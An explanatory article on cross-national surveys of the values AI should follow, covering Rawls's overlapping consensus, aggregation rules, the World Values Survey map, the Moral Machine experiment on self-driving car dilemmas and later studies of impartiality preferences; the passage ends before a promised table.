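# Cross-national survey evidence on agreement and disagreement about the values AI should follow

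## What surveys record and what an overlapping consensus is

Cross-national surveys of AI values compare how people in several countries think artificial intelligence systems should behave. A company that trains a chatbot offers much the same system everywhere, so a student in Lagos and a priest in Kraków use a product whose makers have already decided what it will refuse to do, which opinions it will not express and how it will handle a question about abortion. The surveys are of interest because the makers would like to know which behaviour all of these people could accept.

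Two of the largest AI developers have said that they should not decide alone which values AI should follow. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) rejects the idea that any one person or institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everybody. The company surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide and compared their views with its Model Spec, the public document describing how its models should behave. Anthropic, which makes Claude, describes in *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* its talks with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. Its statement of how Claude should think and act, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), disclaims any fixed set of "correct" values. In a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, Anthropic hopes instead that "many humans across ethical traditions" would recognise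 Claude's conduct as sensible and open-minded.

That hope is about agreement, which can take several forms. People can give the same survey answer, accept a compromise, or hold the same principle for unrelated reasons.

### Stated preferences

A survey records stated preferences, which are what people say they prefer when asked, rather than what they do or would accept after reflection. Their answers can depend on the question's wording and the options offered. For example, most respondents might agree that an AI system should "alert someone" when a user talks about suicide. If the question said "the police" instead of "someone", support would probably fall. If it also offered the option of urging the user to call a helpline, support might fall further, even though nobody had changed their mind.

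A survey percentage describes the people who answered. If researchers drew them at random from a country's adults, the percentage estimates how common a view is among all adults there, within a margin of error. If they were people who happened to visit a website, as in the Moral Machine experiment on the choices of self-driving cars, the percentage describes those visitors, and any wider claim depends on how well the researchers can correct for differences between the visitors and everyone else.

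Even with a perfect sample, the answers themselves may be flawed. *Justice After Identity* (2026), a paper on the ethics of large language models, warns that a system can satisfy preferences that are prejudiced, uninformed or self-defeating, and concludes that preferences are evidence about how to align an AI system but not the final standard. This seems right, but somebody then has to decide which answers are uninformed, and a developer who discounts whatever it dislikes is no longer consulting the public. The paper's suggested model is reflective equilibrium, a method associated with the American philosopher John Rawls, in which people adjust their particular judgements, general principles and background theories until these fit together. People who answer a questionnaire in ten minutes have rarely done much of this.

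### Three results that go by the name of consensus

A thousand separate answers are hard to act on, so researchers aggregate them, which means combining them into one result, such as an average, a majority or a ranking. In cross-national work, writers apply the word "consensus" to at least three such results: a high average across all respondents or all countries, a majority in every country, and an identical rank order, where people everywhere rank the options in the same order, however much they like them. The invented figures below give the percentage of respondents in three countries who approve of four things an AI system might do.

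| Behaviour | Country A | Country B | Country C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admits to being an AI when asked | 96 | 92 | 40 | 76 |
| Declines to recommend an election candidate | 58 | 56 | 54 | 56 |
| Alerts the police to a planned theft | 45 | 30 | 21 | 32 |
| Tells an employer that a worker is job-hunting | 30 | 12 | 9 | 17 |

Admitting to being an AI has by far the highest average support, yet most people in Country C oppose it. Declining to recommend a candidate is the only behaviour with majority support in all three countries, though at a modest 56 per cent. The full rankings differ because Country C reverses the top two behaviours. All three countries agree on the order of the bottom two, ranking alerting the police above informing the employer, but most people in each country reject both. A headline writer could call any of these results a "global consensus", but a developer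 would build a different product depending on which result they followed.

The average also depends on how much weight each country gets. The table weights the three countries equally. If 80 per cent of the people lived in Country C and 10 per cent in each of the others, weighting by population would lower support for admitting to being an AI to 51 per cent, behind declining to recommend a candidate at 55. Another rule, max-min, picks the option whose worst-served group fares best. Applied to each behaviour's lowest national figure, it prefers declining to recommend a candidate (54) to admitting to being an AI (40), whatever the populations are. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) lists these rules and several others, including random choice, letting each user choose, and deliberation, and argues that each encodes a different normative priority. More polling cannot show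 which rule to use, because that is a decision about fairness, and people who take a mean are making that decision even if they don't realise it.

*Justice After Identity* points out that individual preferences may not add up to a coherent collective will, a problem that can remain even after weights are chosen. An example from Condorcet shows how this can happen. Suppose a third of respondents rank caution first, candour second and helpfulness last, another third rank candour first, helpfulness second and caution last, and the remaining third rank helpfulness first, caution second and candour last. Two-thirds then prefer caution to candour, two-thirds prefer candour to helpfulness, and two-thirds prefer helpfulness to caution, so the majority preferences form a cycle even though each respondent's ranking is consistent.

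Developers already aggregate people's preferences, whether or not they run surveys. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard training method, people compare or rate a model's answers, and the training pushes the model towards the ones they favour. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) describes current practice as alignment with average preferences, but allows that engineers could design feedback methods that preserve disagreement or represent minorities. It says developers instead have an incentive to train one coherent pattern of response, because their products have to be consistent and easy to scale.

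### Rawls's overlapping consensus

Rawls used the word "consensus" for something that none of these calculations measures. He asked how a free society can hold together when its members disagree about nearly everything that matters most to them. In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (1987), he took this disagreement to be permanent. People living under free institutions come to hold conflicting religions and philosophies, and he thought only the oppressive use of state power could keep them all to one.

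Rawls called such a view a comprehensive doctrine, meaning a religious, moral or philosophical view that covers much of life and from which a person may support or reject a political principle. Examples include Catholicism, Marxism and utilitarianism, which judges acts and institutions by the total or average welfare they produce. Rawls also counted the liberalisms of Immanuel Kant and John Stuart Mill, because they include ideals of autonomy and individuality that many citizens do not share. A doctrine is fully comprehensive if it fits every recognised value into one precise system, but Rawls thought most people hold loose and only partially comprehensive doctrines.

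In case no comprehensive doctrine can serve as common ground, Rawls proposed something narrower, a political conception of justice. Its principles apply only to a society's main political, social and economic institutions, and as far as possible it presupposes no wider doctrine. It draws on ideas he took to be latent in the public culture of a democracy, such as the idea of society as fair cooperation between free and equal citizens. He did not claim that these ideas could yield only one such conception, and he welcomed competition between rivals.

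An overlapping consensus is agreement on shared political principles that people with different religious, moral or philosophical views each endorse for their own moral reasons. Rawls compared the principles to theorems that different doctrines reach from different premises. In his model case, a religious believer supports toleration and the basic liberties because they understand faith as something that must be free. A follower of Kant or Mill derives the same liberties from a philosophy of autonomy or individuality. A third person, who has no overarching system, considers the political values sufficient in themselves and strong enough, under normal conditions, to outweigh whatever conflicts with them.

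Rawls drew three features from this case. First, the parties agree on a moral conception, which includes principles of justice and an account of the virtues that cooperation needs. Second, they affirm it on moral grounds. Third, because they do, the agreement is stable in the sense that none of them would withdraw support if their own view came to dominate the society.

An overlapping consensus differs from a modus vivendi, a truce that each side keeps only while the balance of power makes it advantageous. Rawls's first illustration of a modus vivendi is a treaty between two states with opposed aims, drafted so that neither gains by breaking it. Both remain ready to pursue their goals at the other's expense if conditions change. His second is religious toleration in the sixteenth century. Catholics and Protestants both held that a ruler had a duty to uphold the true religion and repress heresy,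 so where they tolerated each other, it was because they lacked the strength to do otherwise. One can tell the two kinds of agreement apart by asking what each side would do if it gained power. For example, two believers might both accept a rule that a chatbot must not try to convert its users. If their own church owned the company, the believer who thinks that faith must be free would still keep the rule, while the one who accepted it only out of fear of rival churches' chatbots would drop it.

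A modus vivendi can grow into an overlapping consensus, and Rawls thought that toleration had developed in roughly this way. People first accept a set of liberties reluctantly, as the only alternative to civil war. Over generations they see what the arrangement achieves and come to trust others who keep to it. Few of them work out whether the liberties follow from their religion, merely fit with it or contradict it, and if they later find a contradiction, they may revise the religion. Rawls remarked that it is hard to keep believing in the damnation of people with whom one has long cooperated on fair terms.

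Shaun Young, in *Political Stability and the Need for Moral Affirmation*, doubts that an overlapping consensus would be as stable as Rawls said. Rawls asks citizens only to accept the political conception as reasonable, not to believe it is true. Young argues that their support would survive every shift of power only if they held the conception at least as firmly as the most treasured parts of their own doctrines, and nothing guarantees that they will. Rawls conceded that people might withdraw their support. The objection weakens the promise of lasting stability. It does less damage to the distinction, because a person who would keep the principles after winning power still differs from one who is waiting for a chance to drop them.

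Other readers suspected that an overlapping consensus was really just bargaining. Rawls (1989), in *The Domain of the Political and Overlapping Consensus*, replied that a political conception is not something a dominant group tailors to justify the results it favours. Rawls (2001), in *Justice as Fairness*, considers how to list primary goods, meaning the rights, liberties and all-purpose means that citizens need whatever their aims. One way would be to look at the doctrines actually present in society and take "a kind of average" of what their adherents would demand. Rawls rejects this as political in the wrong way. He starts instead from the idea of fair cooperation, hoping that people with different doctrines will find that they can support the outcome. He settles the principles before looking for support, while a survey researcher works in the opposite order. The political theorist George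 Klosko has argued for starting from what citizens in fact believe.

Rawls's consensus also never included everybody, and it leaves out some people whose answers a survey would count, such as theocrats. His definition in *Political Liberalism* (1993), quoted in the essay *Rawls on political liberalism* (2011), covers "reasonable" doctrines that are likely to last and to attract a sizeable following. The expanded edition (Rawls 2005) makes acceptance of constitutional democracy a basic requirement of a reasonable doctrine. Even so, in a 1998 letter printed in that edition, Rawls judged that Catholicism since the Second Vatican Council and much of Protestantism, Judaism and Islam could support a constitutional democracy, and he excepted only fundamentalism.

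Rawls developed the idea of an overlapping consensus for a single democratic society with a shared public culture. In his account, people enter that society by birth and leave it by death, and they live under laws that the state can force them to obey. He left principles for relations between states to a later stage. Chatbot users share no constitution, many of them live under governments that are not democratic, and any of them can stop using the chatbot. Applying the idea to AI across countries extends it beyond the case Rawls made it for, and that extension needs a separate argument.

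### The World Values Survey and its map

Rawls could assume a shared culture within one democracy, but cross-national researchers have to measure how far culture is shared, usually with the World Values Survey (WVS). Its researchers have repeatedly asked national samples in many countries about their values since 1981. By 2020, the WVS and its sister project, the European Values Study, had together surveyed more than 638,000 respondents in 117 countries or territories, according to *Variations and trends in cultural values across 105 countries, 1980 to 2020* (2020).

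The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel reduced part of this data to a chart with two axes, the Inglehart-Welzel cultural map. They used factor analysis, a statistical technique that looks for a few underlying dimensions in the answers to many questions. The map is based on ten questions, including how important God is in respondents' lives, whether abortion is ever justifiable, how proud respondents are of their nationality and whether most people can be trusted. Two dimensions account for more than 70 per cent of the variation between countries in the answers to these questions.

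On the World Values Survey's cultural map, the vertical axis runs from traditional values at the bottom to secular-rational values at the top. Traditional values stress religion, ties between parents and children, deference to authority and the conventional family. The horizontal axis runs from survival values on the left to self-expression values on the right. Survival values put economic and physical security first. The Swedish Institute for Futures Studies' *World Values Survey* associates self-expression values with quality of life, trust and self-realisation. The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) interprets the horizontal axis as the degree to which people plan their lives independently of obligations to kin. A country can be far along one axis but not the other. Japan and Sweden are both highly secular, but Sweden lies much further towards self-expression.

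The World Values Survey reports that countries have kept remarkably stable positions relative to one another since the early 1980s, even though many of them have moved. Populations that grow richer, better educated and longer-lived tend to move towards the upper right of the map. By calling this shift an "emancipatory moral progression", the organisation judges the upper right to be better, but the survey answers establish only that populations moved.

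Each point on the map is an average, so what the invented table shows about averages applies here too. Two neighbours in one city can be further apart on the map than their country is from another. It is also unclear whether each question measures the same thing in every country, which statisticians call measurement invariance. The ten questions are about God, family, trust and the nation, and none is about how a machine should behave. Researchers still find the map convenient for AI because they can put the same questions to a language model, score its replies as they would a person's, and see which countries it is closest to.

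## The Moral Machine experiment

The Moral Machine, a website that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened in June 2016, asked visitors what a self-driving car should do when a death is unavoidable. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions by more than two million people in 233 countries and territories. They wanted to know whether people around the world agree enough for a "universal machine ethics" to be possible.

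### How the website worked

In every dilemma, a self-driving car's brakes have suddenly failed. Two pictures show the possible outcomes, with the car killing one group if it stays on course and another if it swerves. The visitor reads the question "What should the self-driving car do?" and clicks on the outcome they prefer. Someone who thinks the car should ignore who is in its path has no way to say so. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray later addressed this by adding an option to treat both groups equally.

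The software fills each group with one to five members from a set of 20 characters, including a baby in a pushchair, a pregnant woman, a doctor, an executive, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. Nine factors vary. Six describe the potential victims: whether they are human or animal, how many there are, and their age, sex, fitness and social status. The other three describe the situation: whether the car must swerve to spare them, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally.

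Visitors answered 13 dilemmas per session. Two dilemmas tested each of the six factors about victims, and the remaining one used randomly chosen characters. In an age dilemma, for example, one group might be a boy and a woman and the other a man and an elderly woman, so that each person in the first group had a counterpart in the second who was the same sex and a step older. The software then chose at random whether either group was in the car, which group would die if the car went straight, and who, if anyone, was crossing on red. There are about 26 million such combinations, so hardly anyone saw the same dilemma twice.

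The researchers offered the site in ten languages. After each session it showed visitors which character they had spared most often and how their priorities compared with other people's, and let them share the result on social networks. The site went viral, which brought in answers from nearly everywhere but also meant that respondents selected themselves. About 70 per cent were men, and most were college-educated and in their twenties or thirties.

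Awad and colleagues defend the sample partly by arguing that testing nine factors on representative samples in hundreds of countries would have been nearly impossible. They add that the visitors probably resemble the first people who will buy self-driving cars, though the pedestrians those cars could hit are not all early adopters. The team also checked whether the imbalance mattered in the United States by sorting American respondents into 280 combinations of age, gender, income and education and reweighting them to match census data. Only the estimate for sparing pedestrians changed much. The check assumes that respondents in each group think like the people in that group who did not play the game, and the researchers did not repeat it for other countries.

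Countries that sent many visitors, such as the United States, Russia, Canada, Germany and France, have the most influence on the worldwide results. Awad and colleagues considered weighting all countries equally, which would give Luxembourg as much influence as China, or weighting them by population. They concluded that each choice was justifiable but open to criticism, and left the data unweighted.

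### What the estimates mean

The Moral Machine is a conjoint experiment, a survey design in which people choose between options that vary in several features at once, so that researchers can estimate each feature's influence. The measure of influence is the average marginal component effect (AMCE), which is the average change in the probability that people choose an option when one of its features changes. Here the "option" is sparing a particular group. For age, the formula is

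AMCE = P(spared | younger group) − P(spared | older group)

where each probability averages over everything else that varied. The estimate was 0.49. Read aloud, it means that a group's chance of being spared was 49 percentage points higher if it was the younger group than if it was the older one.

The 0.49 difference for age means that visitors spared the younger group in roughly three age dilemmas out of four, not that 49 per cent of people favour the young. Visitors always spared exactly one group, and in an age dilemma the younger group always faced an older one, so the probabilities of sparing each group add up to 1. Since they differ by 0.49, they must be about 0.745 and 0.255.

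*The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) lists the estimates for all nine factors. The last column below gives each one as an approximate share of choices, calculated the same way.

| Side that visitors favoured | AMCE | Share of choices (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.58 | 79 |
| More lives over fewer | 0.51 | 76 |
| Younger over older | 0.49 | 75 |
| Legal over illegal crossing | 0.35 | 68 |
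| Higher over lower social status | 0.35 | 68 |
| Fit over less fit | 0.16 | 58 |
| Women over men | 0.12 | 56 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.10 | 55 |
| Staying on course over swerving | 0.06 | 53 |

Awad and colleagues suggest the top three preferences as possible building blocks for machine ethics and consider the bottom two too weak to matter much for policy. The preferences in the middle of the table are more awkward for anyone who hopes to base machine ethics on public opinion. The status figure comes from dilemmas between executives and homeless people, in which visitors saved the executives about two times in three. In the dilemmas with random characters, visitors spared a lone criminal less often than a lone dog.

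The software assigned the features at random, so younger groups were no more likely than older ones to be, for example, crossing legally. The difference in how often visitors spared them is therefore an effect of age. The estimates hardly changed with the order of the dilemmas or the side of the screen where a group appeared. Visitors who opened the written description of a scenario showed somewhat stronger preferences than those who relied on the icons, so some people may have misread the icons.

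An AMCE can hide a lot of disagreement, though. It would be about 0.5 if three-quarters of visitors always spared the young and the rest always spared the old, but also if every visitor spared the young three times out of four, depending on the circumstances. In the first case, a large minority rejects the principle of sparing the young, whereas in the second everyone gives age some weight.

The ranking of the factors also depends partly on the experiment's design. At first, age dilemmas never paired two groups of the same age, and species dilemmas never paired two groups of pets. Awad and colleagues later added a small number of such dilemmas but left them out of the main results. They expected that giving them equal representation would halve the effects of species, age, gender, fitness and status, leave the effect of numbers unchanged and raise the effects of the three situational factors.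 On that estimate, the preference for humans would drop to about 0.29 and the preference for the young to about 0.25, both below the preference for people crossing legally, which was already 0.35. People would still favour the young, but that preference would no longer be among the three strongest.

### Agreement across demographic groups

After a session, 492,921 visitors filled in an optional survey about themselves. The researchers split these respondents by age, education, gender, income, political views and religiosity, in most cases comparing the two ends of the scale. For example, they compared the most religious quarter with the least religious, and people earning under $10,000 a year with people earning over $80,000. No split reversed any of the nine preferences. Male respondents, for instance, still spared women more often than men, though by a smaller margin than female respondents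 did. When the researchers put all six characteristics into one statistical model, none of them shifted a preference by as much as 0.1. One of the larger shifts was among more religious respondents, who leaned further towards sparing humans over pets.

This is better evidence of agreement than a high worldwide average. Still, about a quarter of the choices in age dilemmas spared the older group. Among survey respondents, the people who made those choices evidently did not belong to one political or religious camp. Respondents took the survey after finishing the dilemmas, and the researchers warn that the game may have influenced what some of them then said about their politics or religion.

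The agreement between religious and non-religious visitors resembles the pattern that interested Rawls, but the site recorded visitors' choices and not their reasons. A believer may have spared a child because they think adults have a sacred duty to protect children, and an atheist because a child has more years to lose. Others may have followed a rule of thumb. Awad and colleagues point out that visitors could weigh all nine factors or decide that the car should always drive straight.

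### Three clusters of countries

To compare countries, the researchers calculated nine AMCEs for each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents. Samples ranged from 101 to 448,125 people. The researchers then standardised the AMCEs for each factor by subtracting the average across countries from each country's figure and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how far countries typically lie from that average. The resulting standard score shows where a country stands relative to the others, but not which side its people favour.

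For example, suppose there are only three countries, and their AMCEs for sparing the young are 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55. People in all three favour the young, sparing the younger group about 72.5 per cent of the time in the first country and about 77.5 per cent in the third. The average AMCE is 0.50 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so the standard scores are -1, 0 and +1. On a chart of these scores, the first and third countries lie on opposite sides of zero, as if one favoured the old and the other the young.

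Standardising also gives each factor the same influence on the comparison, even if countries barely differ on it. If the three countries had AMCEs of 0.05, 0.06 and 0.07 for staying on course, these too would become -1, 0 and +1. The first and third countries would then appear as far apart on swerving, where people's choices differ by one percentage point, as on age, where they differ by five.

The researchers fed the standard scores into a hierarchical clustering algorithm. It starts by treating each country as a cluster of its own. At every step it merges the two clusters whose union adds least to the variation within clusters, until it has joined all the countries in one tree. Cutting the tree near the top left three large branches:

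- The Western cluster contains North America and much of Protestant, Catholic and Orthodox Europe.
- The Eastern cluster contains Japan, Taiwan and other Confucian societies, together with Islamic countries such as Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.
- The Southern cluster contains Latin America, as well as France and a number of territories with French ties.

The names are only loosely geographical. When the team cut the tree into nine clusters, France was in one with the Czech Republic, Hungary, Mongolia and Morocco. The team compared these nine clusters with nine cultural groups from the Inglehart-Welzel map. If each cluster is labelled with its most common cultural group, the label is right for 59 per cent of countries, far more than with random grouping. Language does not seem to explain the pattern. Spain is in the Western cluster with Portugal, separate from Spanish-speaking Latin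 America, and much the same clusters appear when only decisions that visitors made from the pictures are counted.

The preference for sparing the young and people of higher status is much weaker in the Eastern countries than in the other clusters, and much stronger in the Southern countries. The Southern countries also have a stronger preference for sparing women and fit people, and a weaker one for sparing humans over pets. The Western countries have the strongest preference for leaving the car on its course. The three clusters differ little in how strongly they prefer to spare pedestrians and people who cross legally.

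These are mostly differences of degree, as in the example with three countries. In Awad and colleagues' plots, every country's AMCE for sparing the young is above 0.3, so even where the preference was weakest, visitors spared the younger group about two times in three. Only the three weakest preferences worldwide, for sparing women, sparing pedestrians and staying on course, have estimates that fall to zero in some countries.

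A regulator deciding whether cars should favour the young, all else being equal, would therefore find majority support among visitors in all 130 countries. Differences in the strength of that preference would matter if it conflicted with another principle, such as saving more lives. If a car could save either one child or two pensioners, people in a country with a weaker preference for the young might choose the pensioners, while people elsewhere chose the child. The age dilemmas did not test this choice because they always had equal numbers of people on each side.

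### What goes with the differences between countries

Answers also varied with features of the visitors' countries. Visitors from individualist countries had a stronger preference for saving the greater number, and visitors from collectivist countries had a weaker preference for saving the young, which fits the respect that collectivist cultures have for older people. The study measured individualism with an index from the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede, which is based largely on surveys of IBM employees. Visitors from countries with a stronger rule of law, as measured by the World Bank, more strongly preferred sparing people who crossed legally over jaywalkers. This preference was 3.4 percentage points higher for each standard deviation increase in the rule-of-law index. Visitors from countries with more unequal incomes favoured high-status characters more strongly.

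The most useful result for judging the website is a comparison with the World Values Survey. The team calculated how far each country's nine AMCEs were from those of the United States, and compared this with the country's cultural distance from the United States, based on a large set of World Values Survey questions. The rank correlation was 0.49, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the two rankings match exactly. The website's self-selected users therefore reproduced part of a pattern that survey researchers had found with questions about religion, family and trust, so the differences between countries are unlikely to be just noise.

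The Moral Machine game is not a substitute for a survey. In a model covering 65 countries, cultural and geographical distance together explained about 18 per cent of the variation in Moral Machine distance. Self-selection alone could also produce some of the correlations. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that wealthier people are probably overrepresented among the visitors, especially in unequal countries. If wealthy visitors tend to save characters like themselves, the link between a country's inequality and its players' preference for saving high-status characters may reflect who played more than what the population believes.

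Researchers have since put the same kind of dilemma to language models, whose answers they can compare with these national figures.

### Whether public preferences should decide

German visitors to the website, like those from all the other countries, favoured the young, which contradicts official guidance in Germany. The Ethics Commission's *Automated and Connected Driving* (June 2017) sets out 20 rules for automated driving. Rule 7 puts human life above animals and property, as the website's visitors did, but Rule 9 strictly prohibits any distinction by personal features such as age, gender or physical constitution.

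The commission was more hesitant than the public about saving the greater number of people. It accepted that programming a car to reduce injuries in general might be justifiable if the programming lowers the risk to every road user equally before anyone knows who the victims will be. It compared this with compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but was also in their interest before anyone could identify them. The commission refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several others, and its members could not agree on what a car should do if all of them were already in danger.

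Germany's legislators agreed with the commission. According to *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, the commission's report paved the way for the 2021 act on autonomous driving. The law firm CMS's guide, *Autonomous vehicles law and regulation in Germany*, explains that the law bars vehicles from ranking human lives by personal characteristics but does not explicitly forbid them to consider how many lives are at stake.

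The philosopher John Harris thinks the experiment was misconceived. In *The Immoral Machine* (2019), he attributes a four-step argument to the researchers and rejects every step. On his account, they find out what the public prefers, use this to assure buyers and manufacturers that the cars have the best solutions, treat the public's agreement as a moral licence, and so obtain permission to program cars that kill people outside the vehicle to save those inside. As Paulo and colleagues recount, he compares the method to settling whether the earth is flat by asking people which answer they would like. In his view, public morality develops slowly through history, art, law and experience, and quick clicks in a game cannot replace it. He also cites an 1884 case in which an English court convicted two shipwrecked sailors of murder for killing and eating their cabin boy, to show that the law forbids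 killing the innocent merely because it would save more lives.

The last of Harris's four steps fits the data badly, since visitors slightly preferred to spare pedestrians at the passengers' expense. The third misdescribes what the researchers said about policy. Awad and colleagues write that public preferences should not necessarily be the main arbiter, and that policymakers need not follow them by letting cars favour children. Jean-François Bonnefon, one of the team, later said that the purpose was never to decide by poll what ought to be done. But Awad and colleagues do express the ambition Harris attacks, since they look forward in the same article to machines that "unerringly follow these moral preferences" once a community has settled what it believes to be right.

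Paulo and colleagues defend a more modest use of the data. Democratic legislatures can change the law in response to public opinion, within constitutional limits, so a conflict between a preference and current law does not show that the preference is wrong. The shipwrecked sailors also had to act in an emergency, whereas legislators write general rules in advance. Excluding the public as too ill-informed assumes that someone else is more reliable, but studies of professional philosophers have not found that expertise protects their moral intuitions from the influence of wording and order. Paulo and colleagues accept that a government must be able to overrule a majority that would shift the risk onto a minority, as in an imagined population where 70 per cent are elderly and vote to save the elderly.

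Abby Everett Jaques, in *Why the moral machine is a monster*, objects to the experiment's question because the website presents one crash at a time, while software applies the same rule in every crash. As she puts it, "an algorithm isn't a person, it's a policy". She imagines a supermarket car park full of vehicles that swerve away from children and towards the elderly. Children could run about safely, but old people would have to stop going to the shops. A rule that cars should hit jaywalkers first may look reasonable in a single crash, but as a policy it amounts to a death penalty for a trivial offence. Someone who thinks about policies can also ask for guard rails, better crossings or clearer sightlines, which the website did not offer.

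The car park is an exaggeration, because cars there move slowly and seldom face a choice between two deaths, but the point behind it is sound. A rule that favours the young moves risk onto people who know in advance that they will bear it, which the German commission's condition of equal risk rules out. A defender of the rule could reply that everyone is young before they are old, so each person benefits before bearing the added risk. That would be true of people who grow up with such cars, but today's pensioners would bear that risk without ever having benefited.

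Jaques also argues that the website creates the biases it records. Visitors who see only that one person is an executive and the other is homeless will probably choose on that basis, because they have little else to go on. This is a good reason to distrust the status result, but a weaker objection to the preference for saving more lives, which many people would defend without prompting.

Awad and colleagues argued that the data are useful because rules for self-driving cars work only if people are willing to buy the cars and tolerate them on the roads. A government that gives children no special protection, such as Germany's, should expect to have to explain that choice the first time a car kills a child to spare an adult. The team asked policymakers not to treat the results as the final word and hoped governments would hold their own inclusive consultations.

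## How results change when the question changes

Visitors to the Moral Machine could not endorse Germany's ban on distinguishing victims by age or sex, because they always had to choose one group to save. Other researchers added an option to ignore who the victims were, or replaced certain death with a small risk of death, and reached different conclusions about what people agree on.

### Adding an option to treat people equally

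Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, suspected that the Moral Machine had left out the answer most people would have preferred. They recruited 2,352 people in the United States and Britain, in samples roughly matched to each population by age, gender and ethnicity, and randomly split them into two groups. One group had to choose, for example, whether self-driving cars should kill elderly people to save children or kill children to save elderly people. The other group could also answer that the cars should treat both groups' lives equally. The study asked eight questions, one for each of the Moral Machine's factors except species.

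Of the people who had to choose between men and women, 87.7 per cent saved the women, but 97.9 per cent of those who could choose equal treatment did so. Equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except whether to save more people or fewer.

The 87.7 per cent figure is odd because visitors to the Moral Machine spared women in only about 56 per cent of gender dilemmas. The gap probably comes from the method. On the website, a choice between men and women also involved a swerve, and perhaps a red light or passengers in the car, any of which could outweigh a slight preference for saving women. Someone with the same preference who is asked only about gender has no reason to save the men. A forced choice can therefore produce a near-unanimous answer from a preference that hardly anyone holds strongly.

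Bigman and Gray reworded the third answer, "treat equally", for a second study with 843 Americans from an online panel, because the phrase sounds pleasant and does not mention killing. The new wording said that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still wanted the car to ignore gender (92.6 per cent), fitness (88.8) and social status (84.7), but 53.1 per cent now preferred to spare people who obeyed the law over people who broke it.

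In a third study, 993 Americans chose which of two self-driving cars should be allowed on the road. The first car's decisions depended only on the situation, such as how many people were at risk and whether the car would have to swerve. The second car's decisions also depended on personal features, including age, gender and status. The first car won 89.9 per cent of the votes. This result is weaker than it looks, because anyone who objected to just one of the personal features, such as social status, had a reason to reject the second car. The vote therefore provides little evidence of what people think about using age alone.

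Bigman and Gray also ask readers to imagine a Moral Machine that made people choose between black and white pedestrians. The combined choices might well reveal a racial bias, but few people would conclude that the public wants racist cars. The thought experiment is persuasive because people already agree that race should not count. People disagree about whether age should count, and the analogy with race cannot resolve that disagreement.

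### The Moral Machine team's reply

In a reply that *Nature* printed with the criticism, the Moral Machine team accepted that the method affects the answers, but argued that visitors could still have ignored age, since every dilemma involved at least one other factor they could use to decide. If millions had done this, age would have come last among the nine factors instead of third. That is true, but this would have been hard for visitors. They would have had to arrive with a principle, or form one early, and then stick to it through 13 dilemmas, even when the pictures showed children and pensioners about to die.

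The team objected mainly to the wording. Two of Bigman and Gray's three answers contained the word "kill" and the third did not, so the third sounded as if it harmed no one. Fewer people would choose the same policy if it were described as having the car "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". The team also noted that support for equal treatment fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions when Bigman and Gray reworded the option. Some of that drop may be due to the change of sample, since the second study recruited only Americans and did not match them to the population.

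The team also had unpublished data from the website. After answering 13 dilemmas, visitors could open a page with nine sliders, one per factor. The slider for age had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, and the middle meant valuing both equally. Each slider started at a rough estimate of the visitor's preference based on the choices they had just made, which they could correct if they disagreed. More than 99 per cent of those who saw the page moved at least one slider, so the team had explicit preferences from 585,531 people.

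For four factors (species, number of lives, age and obeying the law), the most common slider position was away from the middle, in the same direction as the choices in the dilemmas. For the four factors that had mattered least in the dilemmas (gender, fitness, passengers against pedestrians, and swerving), the most common position was the middle. The two methods gave clearly different results only for social status, where people had saved high-status characters in the dilemmas but most often valued both groups equally on the slider. The team suggested that the dilemmas had picked up an implicit bias that the same people would be unhappy to see a car act on. Because some users might have left a slider untouched out of laziness, the team repeated the analysis with only those who had moved the slider in question, and found the same pattern.

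The two sides disagree less than their exchange suggests. Both found that people mostly want cars to ignore gender, fitness and social status when given a way to say so. They still disagree mainly about age, and neither method measures views on it neutrally. The slider users had volunteered for a game about who should die and had just played 13 rounds of it, while Bigman and Gray's first group of respondents saw an option with flattering wording. Neither set of figures shows whether countries differ on this, because the team pooled its slider data worldwide and Bigman and Gray, who acknowledge that preferences may vary across cultures, surveyed two Western countries.

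### What "equal" treatment requires

Suppose a car is about to hit a woman and can save her only by swerving into a man. Treating them equally might mean tossing a coin, which gives each the same chance of survival, or ignoring their sex and staying on course, which kills the woman because she happened to be in the way. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, conclude that what people want should be called "impartiality", not "equality". In the sense they take from the philosopher Bernard Gert, a choice is impartial if a certain kind of consideration, here the victims' personal characteristics, does not influence it.

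Impartiality in this sense rules out some reasons for a decision but doesn't settle what the car should do, so a programmer also needs a decision rule. The car could stay on course, choose at random, alternate between victims from one crash to the next, or save as many people as possible. All of these rules are impartial, but they can lead to different deaths. If one person is in the car's path and three are beside it, random choice gives the three no better chance than the one, whereas a rule to save the most lives always spares the three. Some cases need two rules. If a car will kill a mother and her child by staying on course, only the child by swerving left, or only the mother by swerving right, the rule to save the most lives requires a swerve but doesn't specify a direction. A random choice between left and right can then settle the direction.

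To find out which rules people like, Paulo and colleagues gave 102 people recruited online three dilemmas, each with two possible victims: a child or an elderly person, a doctor or a homeless person, and a man or a woman. Each dilemma came in three versions. In every version, two answers named a victim and the third was impartial, but the impartial answer varied between staying on course, choosing at random and alternating. Respondents chose the impartial answer 68 per cent of the time overall, with 76 per cent choosing it when it meant staying on course, 67 per cent when it meant random choice and 61 per cent when it meant alternation. In another survey, described in *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, people similarly preferred the car to stay in its lane and make an emergency stop, whether or not that led to the best outcome.

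The dilemma affected the results more than the rule did. The table shows the figures for gender and age alongside those from Bigman and Gray's first two studies.

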